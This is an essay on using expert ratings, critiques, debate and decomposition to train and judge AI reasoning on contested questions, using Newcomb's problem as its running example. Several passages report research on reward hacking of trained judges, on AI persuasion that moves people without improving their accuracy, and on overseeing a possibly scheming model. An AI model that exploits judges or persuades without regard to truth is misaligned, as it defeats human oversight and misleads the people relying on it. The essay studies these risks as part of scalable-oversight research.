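A developer can measure how much training has narrowed a model's range of arguments by asking the reference model and the trained model the same contested questions several hundred times each. Experts, or another model whose work they check, then sort the answers by conclusion and main argument. The developer compares how many different arguments each model produced and how often each argument appeared.

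The number of samples limits what this test can detect. If 300 answers include no argument for one box, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. A sample of that size is enough to notice a fall from 10%. But if the true rate were one in 43,000, the developer would need about 130,000 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one example.

Readers should also check that each argument makes sense, as Yue and colleagues did with maths problems. An answer that reaches "take one box" through nonsense doesn't show that the model can still make the case for it. A model that produces more arguments isn't necessarily better, since the extra ones may all be bad.

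The other test looks for particular arguments. Before training, experts from each school list the arguments they think a good answer should know about, including ones that most of their colleagues reject. The developer then tests both models in three ways:

- Ask the question without mentioning any argument.
- Ask for the strongest objections to the majority's view.
- Name an argument and ask the model to explain it.

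Experts who hold the minority view should grade the explanations, because its opponents may accept a caricature of it. If an argument disappears only from the first test, the model can still explain it but no longer brings it up unprompted, and changing the instructions may be enough to restore it. If the trained model can't explain an argument that the reference model explained well, the damage is more serious, and the developer should add demonstrations of the argument or return to an earlier version of the model.

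Experts can only list arguments they know, so this test would miss a correct argument that none of them has thought of. Before training starts, the developer can ask experts from both schools to read a sample of the reference model's answers that match nothing on the list. Most of these answers will be worthless, but any argument in them that the experts can't easily refute should go on the list.

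## Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Suppose someone objects to answer A, the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, by saying that the predictor might move the money after you choose. All ten experts would reject this objection because the problem rules that out, even though seven accept A's conclusion and three don't. If experts agree about enough objections, a developer can train a model on their ratings of arguments without first deciding which choice is right.

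*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2025) applies this idea to "conceptual questions", contested questions that people can still make progress on by debating arguments. Philosophers have settled few of their big debates, but people on both sides often agree about which arguments are important.

Cooper and colleagues also think that arguments are easier to judge in context. For example, utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most total well-being, has trouble with cases involving infinite well-being. That is a fair objection to someone who defends the theory without restriction, but almost irrelevant to someone who defends it only for finite cases. A rater can see this without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

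### What the raters score

The Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset contains position texts, critiques of them, and experts' ratings of the critiques. Its topics include decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind, politics and AI safety. In the September 2025 paper, the dataset had 951 rated critiques of 442 positions, and language models wrote about half of the critiques. By August 2026 it had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, according to *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026).

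One position is an attempt to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

- Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports a belief, and someone who rejected morality altogether could accept it. A better critique is that the second premise is itself a moral claim, since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Emery Cooper, the main rater, scored both critiques from 0 to 1 on seven criteria:

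| Criterion | What it measures | Critique of first premise | Critique of second premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 | 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0 | 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument | 0 | 0 |
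| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 | 1 |

Two other raters' scores were all within 0.2 of Cooper's. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, gave the mistaken critique an overall score of 0.9.

Centrality multiplied by strength measures how much of the position a critique refutes. If the product is 0.25, someone who began certain of the position should end up 75% confident in it. Raters have to imagine this reader, who found the position convincing and hadn't thought of any objections, instead of reporting how far the critique changed their own confidence. They also have to ignore appeals to authority, so a critique of answer B that points out that seven of our ten experts favour two boxes would get a strength of 0.

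Researchers test a model by comparing its ratings of the same critiques with the experts'. The 2025 paper does this partly with pairs of critiques of the same position. If the expert gave them 0.45 and 0.43 and the model rates the second higher, the error is 0.02. If the expert gave them 1 and 0, the same mistake is an error of 1. Random ratings had an average error of 0.173, and GPT-5's ratings had an average error of 0.080. According to Epoch AI, the current LMCA score is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

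### Who did the rating

Cooper rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the August 2026 version and supplied about two-thirds of all the ratings, so a model does well on LMCA largely by agreeing with one person. Other researchers also use a single rater's scores as their standard. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) compares models with one reference rater on 747 human-written critiques from the dataset.

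The team did check that person's ratings against others. Four researchers independently rated 52 critiques, and two more rated the first 43 and the first 23 of them. They then discussed their differences for seven to eight hours. On a measure that combines errors across the criteria, each rater's initial scores were on average 0.081 to 0.127 away from the group's final average. After discussion, the range was 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's ratings were 0.169 away. The raters' figures slightly overstate their agreement, because each rater's scores are part of the average. Discussion reduced most large disagreements to 0.3 or less, which is still a big difference on a scale from 0 to 1.

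Cooper and colleagues estimate from the agreement between experts that a model giving the best possible ratings would score about 85 on LMCA instead of 100, because the human ratings are noisy. If the noise is unrelated to anything else, a correlation of 0.85 means that about 72% of the variation in the recorded ratings (0.85 squared) is common to the raters, and the other 28% is noise.

The raters' agreement could partly reflect a shared mistake. Suppose that, of the 72%, 52 points come from the quality of the critiques and 20 come from a bias that all the raters share. A model with the same bias could score 85, while a model that judged every critique perfectly would score only 72, because the square root of 0.52 is about 0.72. The ceiling therefore shows how closely a model could match raters like these, and a model would lose points for avoiding their bias.

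The four researchers who rated all 52 critiques probably share some blind spots. They co-wrote the dataset paper, worked from the same rubric, and wrote some of the critiques themselves. The long critiques they wrote nearly always got high ratings. Raters couldn't see who had written a critique, but Cooper and colleagues admit that it was often obvious. The high ratings may be deserved, but agreement within the team can't establish that.

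Outside raters would be a better test, especially philosophers who reject some of the team's assumptions. Rating a short critique takes the team about 5 to 15 minutes, so an outsider could rate 52 of them in roughly 4 to 13 hours. If outsiders agreed with the team before any discussion, the ratings would deserve more trust.

### Consistency and decision theory

LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which researchers at Anthropic and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research introduced in August 2026. Two other tests make up 20% each.

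ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are logically consistent. For example, a tester could ask one copy of a model how likely it is that two-boxing is rational, and another copy how likely it is both that two-boxing is rational and that humans have free will. To be consistent, the second probability can't be higher than the first. Models generated almost 14,000 constraints like this, and the researchers checked and approved the 567 that count towards the index.

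DTBench tests reasoning about problems like Newcomb's, in which someone can predict the model's behaviour or the model interacts with copies of itself. According to Epoch AI, it has 407 multiple-choice questions with objectively correct answers. Oesterheld wrote most of them, and a second expert checked every answer. Another 130 questions cover a model's attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box, and aren't scored because they have no objectively correct answer. Random guessing gets 40% on the scored questions, and Claude Fable 5 got 98%.

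As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index, at 73.6 out of 100 (give or take 2.1). The estimated ceiling is 91, which follows from the weights:

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91

Top scores on LMCA had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely predict that it will begin to saturate in about a year.

An inconsistent model must be wrong somewhere. If it gives a 30% chance that two-boxing is rational, but a 50% chance that two-boxing is rational and free will exists, at least one of those numbers is wrong. But a consistent model can still be wrong. One model could be certain that two-boxing is rational, and another certain that one-boxing is. If each applied its view consistently, both could score 100 on ACCoRD, even though they can't both be right.

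DTBench has a similar limit. A model that answers 98% of the scored questions correctly can reason very well about Newcomb-like problems, but our ten experts can too, and they disagree about which boxes to take.

### Training a model to judge arguments

The same expert ratings can serve as training data. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, a post from August 2026, reports an attempt to train Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized language model, on them.

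The model reads a position and a critique, then assigns a probability to each digit from 0 to 9 without writing out any reasoning. Its rating is the average of the digits, weighted by those probabilities. Training moves the probabilities towards a bell curve centred on the expert's rating, which penalises ratings close to the expert's much less than distant ones. Experts only have to rate critiques, not write ideal reasoning for the model to imitate.

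The researchers split the data five ways and always tested the judge on critiques it hadn't seen. It ranked critiques better after training on all five splits, and closed about half the gap to Claude Opus 4.8. On one split they also tried training for longer, and tested the judge on Mandarin translations of the critiques:

| Ranking error on one split | Before training | After 3 passes through the data | After 12 passes |
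|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

Most of the improvement came from recognising worthless critiques. One test set included 58 model-written critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The untrained model gave them an average of 0.72 and rated 29% of them 0.9 or above. After training, it rated none of them that high. For worthless critiques written by people, the share fell from 10% to 0%. (The dataset's authors had used AI judges to help choose the model-written critiques, which may have made them somewhat more likely to fool this one.)

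Other models also accept objections too readily. In *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 proposed counterexamples to definitions of everyday concepts such as "game" and "friend". Another copy of the model judged 60 of these counterexamples and accepted 60%, while five human raters accepted 32% on average.

A judge could improve on LMCA just by learning to give lower ratings to text that sounds model-written, since most model-written critiques in the dataset are weak. The researchers therefore tested their judge on rewritten critiques, and it still outperformed the untrained model. In Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the untrained model on two of the five splits after three training passes, although longer training may fix this.

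These tests make it unlikely that the judge had merely memorised the wording of the training critiques, though the researchers note that other superficial cues could remain after a rewrite. The tests also can't reveal errors in the ratings themselves. If the expert underrates a certain kind of objection, a judge trained on those ratings will probably underrate it in any language.

The researchers want to use judges like this one as reward models, but they expect reward hacking, in which a model exploits the judge's weaknesses instead of reasoning better, to be a major challenge. The trained judge rated none of 100 worthless critiques at 0.9 or above, but the true rate of such errors could still be up to about 3%. At that rate, a model that wrote 50 worthless critiques would have a 78% chance of getting at least one rated that highly, and optimisation would then make such critiques more common.

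### Rubrics for moral reasoning

LMCA uses the same seven criteria for every critique, while *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives each of 1,000 moral dilemmas its own rubric, a list of points that a good answer should include or avoid. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria and weighted each from −3 to +3. An AI judge decides which criteria an answer meets. Because the criteria concern reasoning, an answer should be able to score well whichever option it recommends.

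Two experts who graded the same answers agreed closely on which criteria each answer met (chance-corrected kappa of 0.75). Their agreement shows that the criteria are clear enough to apply, but the criteria could still be the wrong ones.

The researchers also tested whether the rubrics favour one side. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote good arguments for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group did the same for the opposite conclusion. The groups' average scores were 0.53 and 0.55, which the researchers take as evidence that the rubrics are neutral. But even if every rubric strongly favoured its author's own view, the averages would probably be close, because random assignment would put about half the favoured arguments in each group. Comparing the two scores within each dilemma would be a better test.

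Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, found a different problem with the rubrics. Many criteria didn't follow MoReBench's instructions, which required criteria that most good answers would meet and that weren't tied to one line of argument. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check 11,450 criteria against these requirements and propose new wording for those that failed. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the proposals. The two models changed 44% of the criteria, and the average score of 13 tested models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

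If the AI reviewers were right, the philosophers had often made their own approach to a dilemma the standard for everyone else. However, AI models may be too quick to judge that a test for AI models is too strict. The new rubrics also separate good answers from mediocre ones less well. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0 on them, about the same as the much more capable Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Zhu and Lazar also had 11 models write their own rubrics for the dilemmas. On a set of 100 dilemmas, they counted 5,748 points that appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 that appeared only in the philosopher's. The models' rubrics more often included points about whether an answer separated facts from assumptions and connected its reasons to its conclusion, while the philosophers' more often mentioned general duties and effects on someone's career or reputation. These counts can't show which points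 were insightful and which were unnecessary.

It is still unclear how much philosophers would agree about what belongs in a rubric. Each MoReBench rubric came from one expert and a reviewer who could see that expert's list. Two philosophers working separately might produce quite different lists.

### Can raters set the conclusion aside?

In theory, an argument's strength is separate from anyone's view of its conclusion. Suppose two experts agree that an objection should halve the odds that a position is true. One goes from 90% confidence in the position to about 82%, and the other from 20% to about 11%. They still disagree about the position, but they rate the objection as equally strong.

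How much an objection should change someone's mind depends on what else they believe. One LMCA position is that selecting a deaf child through IVF is morally similar to deafening a newborn. One critique of this position relies on the fact that the deaf child would not otherwise have existed, and on the view that an act is wrong only if it makes some particular person worse off. Many people find this view appealing, but there are well-known arguments against it. Raters sometimes disagreed about how much such arguments should count against a critique.

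Differing intuitions can also make raters disagree about an argument's strength. Another LMCA position is that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and suggests that it would be odd to call only the first free to walk. Four raters gave this critique strengths of 0.30, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.83, and a large disagreement remained after discussion. Someone who already thinks freedom depends on what a person can do will probably find the comparison more convincing.

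Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that their own intuitions influenced their ratings of arguments, and that people's intuitions are often closely tied to their conclusions. But they found that this caused much less disagreement than differences in how raters interpreted a text. In one case, raters with opposite views about a critique's conclusion largely agreed about its strength. This is encouraging, but it comes from a small group of colleagues, who accept that other raters might have produced different results.

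Drucker and Mahowald's raters agreed much less. The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged whether each of the 60 counterexamples worked. Any two of them agreed on between 57% and 78% of the cases, and kappa ranged from only 0.10 to 0.38. They all accepted that a stressed poker player who isn't enjoying the game refutes the definition of a game as an activity done for fun, but they split over whether a mother who says "You left the milk out again" refutes the definition of accusing as saying that someone did something wrong. A longer rubric and some discussion might have raised agreement. But a counterexample works only if the rater shares the intuition behind it, so it isn't surprising that experts disagree about specific objections as well as conclusions.

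The same thing would happen with the central objection to answer A, that people who take both boxes reliably leave with less money. One-boxers think this comes close to refuting A, while two-boxers think it hardly counts. If our ten experts rated the objection's strength, their ratings would again split roughly seven to three. Cooper and colleagues themselves name one-boxing as a view that can force raters to take sides.

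Accurate ratings of arguments don't guarantee a correct conclusion. The geologists who rejected Wegener's theory of continental drift had a sound objection to the forces he proposed. A fair panel would have rated that objection highly, even though the continents had moved. A model trained on such ratings could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about drift.

A developer can measure how much raters' conclusions affect their ratings. Each expert first records which answer they favour, then rates the strength of the same objections to both A and B. Suppose one-boxers and two-boxers both give an average rating of 0.05 to the objection that the predictor might move the money, but the objection about leaving with less money averages 0.15 among two-boxers and 0.85 among one-boxers. The developer can train on the first rating, but should store the second separately for each camp. If the camps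 differ this much on most objections, rating arguments is little better than voting on answers.

Agreement between rival camps about an objection is better evidence than agreement within one camp, because a shared liking for the conclusion can't explain it. Both camps might still be making the same mistake. And with only three one-boxers on our panel, one unusual rater could shift that camp's average a lot, so the developer would need to recruit more one-boxers.

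## Helping the judge with critiques, debate and decomposition

Experts can only rate the objections put to them. If answer A ran to forty pages and contained one bad step, all ten of our experts might miss it, whichever boxes they favour. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems whose output is too long or difficult for people to check unaided. Work on this problem has produced three main proposals. A model can point out faults in an answer, two models can argue opposite sides in front of a person, or a model can split the question into parts small enough for a person to check.

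### Critiques written by a model

In a critique, a model lists what seems wrong with an answer, and the annotator reads both before judging the answer. This works if faults are easier to confirm than to find. For example, an annotator might skim past a sentence in an answer about Newcomb's problem that wrongly says the predictor fills the boxes after you choose. Once a critique quotes that sentence, the annotator needs only a few seconds to check it against the statement of the problem.

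*FindTheFlaws* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which model-written critiques helped evaluators find about 50% more flaws in summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise code. These critics caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless". They also reported bugs that didn't exist, but contractors working with a critic reported fewer of these than the critic did alone, and caught about as many real bugs.

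Critiques can be wrong, so someone has to check them too. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tested this extra layer of checking on maths questions from China's university entrance exam. A small model answered 46% of the questions correctly. People who reviewed its answers were right 53% of the time, and people who reviewed its critiques of those answers did only slightly better, at 56%.

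It matters a lot which parts of a model's work the annotator sees. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked online workers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. An AI checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. The researchers focused on the 280 sentences where the checker was least confident, and showed different groups of workers different parts of its output.

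Without help, workers were right about 71.3% of the sentences that the checker got right and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Search results and quotations raised their accuracy to 79.3% where the checker was right and did not lower it where the checker was wrong. When workers also saw the checker's reasoning and verdict, they reached 86% where the checker was right, but were significantly less accurate than unaided workers where it was wrong.

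Jain and colleagues then used the checker's verdict when it was confident, and otherwise took a majority vote of workers who saw quotations. This was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the checker alone. They chose the confidence threshold that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. Once workers had gained practice, the quotations no longer helped, and showing the full output with a confidence score made them less accurate.

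In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous. In one condition, raters saw three possible answers from the model Sonnet, each with a short rationale. The majority of three raters was right 61.7% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But on questions that Sonnet got wrong when answering alone, their accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with the help. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not explain the whole drop.

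This kind of help could make our panel less informative without anyone noticing. If all ten experts read the same critique and defer to it, the developer learns little more from their votes than from the critique itself. The developer should record each expert's judgement before and after showing the critique, and should leave any overall verdict out of it.

### Debate

Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of a model defend opposite answers for a few rounds, each attacking the other's claims, and a judge picks the winner. If the developer uses debate for training, the winner gets the reward.

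Debate relies on the assumption that it is easier to expose a falsehood than to defend one against a capable opponent. Suppose one model claims that a 200-page trial report found no serious side effects. If its opponent points to a table on page 140 that lists three deaths, the judge can settle the matter by reading that page.

In this example the debaters know something that the judge doesn't, and early experiments created the same gap on purpose. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reviews this work. Khan and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about a passage that the judge couldn't read. Debate helped the judge more than a single adviser did, but that advantage weakens when the judge can read the passage too. Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on maths, coding and logic problems that the judge could see in full, and found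 smaller gains. Some of the original benefit therefore probably came from debaters retrieving evidence for the judge, rather than from better judgement of the evidence.

Elasky and colleagues then tested when debate helps a weaker AI judge that can see everything. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic chose whether to agree. The judge's score averaged how well it identified right solutions and how well it identified wrong ones. Adding the critic raised this score by about 14 to 16 points under the main prompts for three of the five pairs of models they tried, and made no measurable difference for the other two.

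In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that a single critique gave almost all the benefit, and that rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable.

A debate about Newcomb's problem would resemble these later experiments more than the ones with a hidden passage. One debater could catch the other misdescribing the boxes. But our ten experts already know the main arguments on both sides, so neither debater could quote a passage that settles the question.

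### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Participants judged claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides with access to relevant sources. In others, a single copy argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time.

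| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate helped mainstream judges more than a single adviser did, in large part because they abandoned a correct answer less often (in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of single-adviser sessions). Sceptics were also more accurate after debates than after hearing one adviser, but the 4.7-point difference could easily be due to chance.

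Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger study with 507 people and ten less familiar topics, including the history of supersonic aircraft. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a single adviser. Before the debate, judges were less accurate than the 50% expected from guessing, so we would expect about half of the improvement even if they had ignored the debate and guessed afterwards.

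Letting human judges discuss the debate added nothing, while a simple vote among them did well (43.1% before the debate, 62.5% after). When the panel was seven copies of the same AI model, judges who held a correct minority view gave it up in discussion 16.5% of the time, while those who held a wrong one corrected it only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, judges gave up correct minority views 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. A developer who lets our experts discuss a debate should therefore keep their votes from before the discussion, because the three one-boxers may give in to the majority.

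All of these experiments needed questions with known answers to measure the judges' accuracy. For future tests, Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that experts can judge but non-experts can't, and finished research projects whose results the model hasn't seen. Both are good tests of whether help gets existing knowledge to someone who lacks it. Contested questions pose a different problem, because nobody can show that their answer is correct.

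*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) did use subjective questions. The paper presents its main finding, stated in the title, as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. The finding is less reassuring for a contested question. A model trained on our panel's votes would almost always favour taking two boxes, so it might also argue better for two boxes, whether or not that is the rational choice.

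### Persuasion without accuracy

Debate rewards a model for winning over a judge, and AI systems are already very good at changing people's minds. The preprint *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In one, AI systems competed with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to change people's views on UK policies. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI systems moved views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

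The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. Its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the human debaters. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

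Most of the effect on opinions faded within five to ten months, but developers collect an annotator's judgement within minutes of the argument, before the effect has had time to fade.

These participants heard only one side, and nobody had asked them to work out the truth. In a debate, an opponent can expose a false claim, and if the two debaters are equally persuasive, their skills may cancel out. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether rhetoric still matters when both sides speak. The researchers had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, they had rewritten one side's speeches to use jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or anchoring, which tries to fix the judge's view early. The rewritten side sometimes accused the culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect.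 On average, verdicts moved 8.6 points towards the side using the technique (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2).

That figure may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric, because the researchers kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one of six AI judges. The longer speeches also contained an additional reason, so their effect didn't come from style alone. But the design is good because it uses each technique on both sides, which separates persuasion from accuracy.

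To see how, let a be judges' accuracy when the technique supports the right answer, b their accuracy when it supports the wrong answer, and c their accuracy without it. Then

persuasion = (a − b) / 2

gain in accuracy = (a + b) / 2 − c

In Rahman and colleagues' results, the single adviser changed many judges' minds without making judges more accurate overall. Their counts show that judges ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser defended the right answer and 37% when it defended the wrong one. The adviser therefore moved judges about 23 points toward whichever answer it defended. The average of the two figures is about 61%, almost exactly where judges had started.

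A good test should also record what judges think before they hear the arguments, so researchers can count how many move from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. It should include a group who spend the same time with the evidence but hear no advocate. Otherwise, the effect of extra reading time could look like a benefit of debate.

For Newcomb's problem, a developer can measure only persuasion, because measuring the gain in accuracy would require knowing which choice is rational. If arguing at greater length helps a side persuade the experts, limiting both sides to the same number of words is a sensible precaution.

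### Splitting the question into parts

In decomposition, the judge checks small pieces instead of weighing a whole case. A model splits a question into parts, people answer the parts they can, and a rule combines the results. If a part is still too hard, the model can split it again. The method assumes that the parts are easier to judge than the whole, and that correct answers to the parts lead to a correct answer overall.

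For example, an assistant might claim a trial showed that a drug halved deaths among people over 60. Without having to judge the whole claim, a person could separately check whether the trial assigned patients to the drug at random, whether it reported deaths by age, and whether half as many people over 60 died in the group that took the drug.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a selective version of decomposition in which models handle the parts they are confident about and people handle the rest. When Shi and colleagues tested a version of this with Gemini, overall accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. On one set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly reviewed its answers. Jain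 and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which showing people the separate steps could reduce blind trust in an AI system but also lead them to reject good advice.

The selective version has a weakness on contested questions. Shi and colleagues estimated confidence by having the model answer each part several times and measuring how often the answers agreed. A model trained on our seven-to-three vote at the usual settings gives the majority's view almost every time, so its measured confidence would be close to 100% on the principle that the experts dispute. It would then fill in the part that most needs a person. A developer should instead send people any part on which experts are known to disagree, however high the measured confidence.

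### Two objections to decomposition, and a reply

Bowkis and colleagues object that some parts of a difficult question will still need disputed judgement. Their example, from AI safety research, is deciding how much an experiment on one model reveals about whether a different model is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. Experts may disagree about this part just as they disagree about the overall conclusion, whereas existing methods assume that one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. A mistake here could undermine every conclusion that relies on the experiment. In Newcomb's problem, if answer A were split into parts, the experts would agree about the boxes and the arithmetic but still be divided seven to three over what makes a choice rational.

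They also object that existing methods don't say how to recombine uncertain parts whose errors are correlated. Steps in a proof are easy to combine because each either holds or fails, but combining parts is much harder when each comes with a probability. Suppose an argument needs ten steps and each has a 95% chance of being right. The whole argument has about a 60% chance of being right if the errors are independent, and a 95% chance if they always occur together. Checking each step separately doesn't show which figure is closer.

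When separate pieces of evidence support the same conclusion, correlation has the opposite effect and makes the total weaker. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new AI system isn't scheming. Suppose the chance of scheming was 50% before the papers, and each paper independently doubles the odds that the system isn't scheming. The chance of scheming then falls to about 0.1%. Now suppose that all ten papers rely on one assumption, which still has a 10% chance of being false after we have read them, and that they provide no evidence if it is false. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, roughly fifty times higher, even though a reviewer might find nothing wrong with any single paper.

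Bowkis and colleagues say that decomposition still helps if people can judge each part more accurately than the whole, but they leave open how often this is true in AI safety research.

For decomposition to help, the parts may need to be much easier to judge than the whole question. Suppose a judge is right about a whole question 60% of the time, and that decomposing it requires the judge to get three parts right, with independent errors. At 90% accuracy on each part, the judge gets all three right 73% of the time, up from 60%. At 80%, the judge gets all three right only 51% of the time and would do better to consider the question as a whole. The break-even point is about 84% accuracy on each part.

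For answer A, the disputed principle is probably no easier to judge than the conclusion, so decomposition is unlikely to make the experts more accurate about which boxes to take.

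## What approval can certify when no one can settle the answer

A developer may recruit experts from rival schools, give them good critiques to read, record every vote, and find that most of them approve the model's answer to Newcomb's problem. Whether that approval justifies telling users that experts have confirmed the answer depends on two numbers, and nobody can measure either of them for this question.

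### Two approval rates

The two numbers are how often annotators approve correct answers and how often they approve incorrect ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them:

odds that an answer is correct after approval = odds before × (approval rate for correct answers / approval rate for incorrect answers)

Suppose an answer has a 50% chance of being correct before anyone judges it. If annotators approve 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, approval triples the odds that the answer is correct, raising the chance to 75%. If they approve 90% of both, approval leaves the chance at 50%.

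Training can turn the first situation into the second even with the same annotators. Optimisation favours answers that people approve, and a model that can't find a correct answer may still produce a convincing wrong one. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators approved 30% of wrong programs before optimisation and 48% afterwards. The next table shows the effect of such a change if the approval rate for correct answers stays at 90%.

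| Approval rate for incorrect answers | Chance that an approved answer is correct |
|---|---|
| 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 48% | 65% |
| 90% | 50% |

These figures also depend on the assumption that half of the model's answers are correct. If only one in ten is correct, and raters approve 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones, an approved answer has a 25% chance of being correct.

To estimate the two rates, someone has to sort answers into correct and incorrect without relying on the annotators. The incorrect answers should come from the trained model, because optimisation has selected those errors for being convincing. Errors that the developer planted by hand would probably be easier to catch and would make the annotators look better than they are. The sample also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. If annotators approve 9 of 30 incorrect answers, the 95% confidence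 interval for the rate runs from about 17% to 48%, so the chance that an approved answer is correct could be anywhere from 65% to 84%.

Nobody can check which experts are right about the rational choice in Newcomb's problem. Suppose about seven in ten experts on a panel choose A over B. Each expert may have a 70% chance of picking the right answer, in which case A is right, or they may share an error that leaves each with only a 30% chance, in which case B is right. Under either explanation, we would expect a similar panel to split the same way, so more votes can't help us choose between them.

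A developer can still start with some trust in the experts. Suppose the developer has no view about the boxes, but thinks there is an 80% chance that the experts are right 70% of the time and a 20% chance that they are right only 30% of the time. The seven-to-three vote then gives A a 78% chance of being correct. If a thousand experts split the same way, that chance would rise to its limit of 80%. A second developer who starts with 40% trust in the experts would give A a 41% chance after the same seven-to-three vote.

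The first developer's trust may be reasonable, since people who have studied a question for years usually do better than guessing. But that trust comes from an opinion about decision theorists that the developer held before collecting any feedback. The developer uses the votes to get from that opinion to a belief about the boxes, although the votes don't support the opinion.

Approval still rules out a lot of bad answers. Decision theorists reliably reject arguments that misdescribe the problem, and a developer can measure how reliably. Their approval is therefore good evidence that an argument describes the problem correctly.

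### Errors that survive review

The approval rate for incorrect answers matters even more when a model produces whole pieces of research, because readers see only the work that passed review. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors left in AI-produced research after review will be harder to find than those left in human research. They write about AI safety research, but most of their reasons apply to any long answer that people have to approve.

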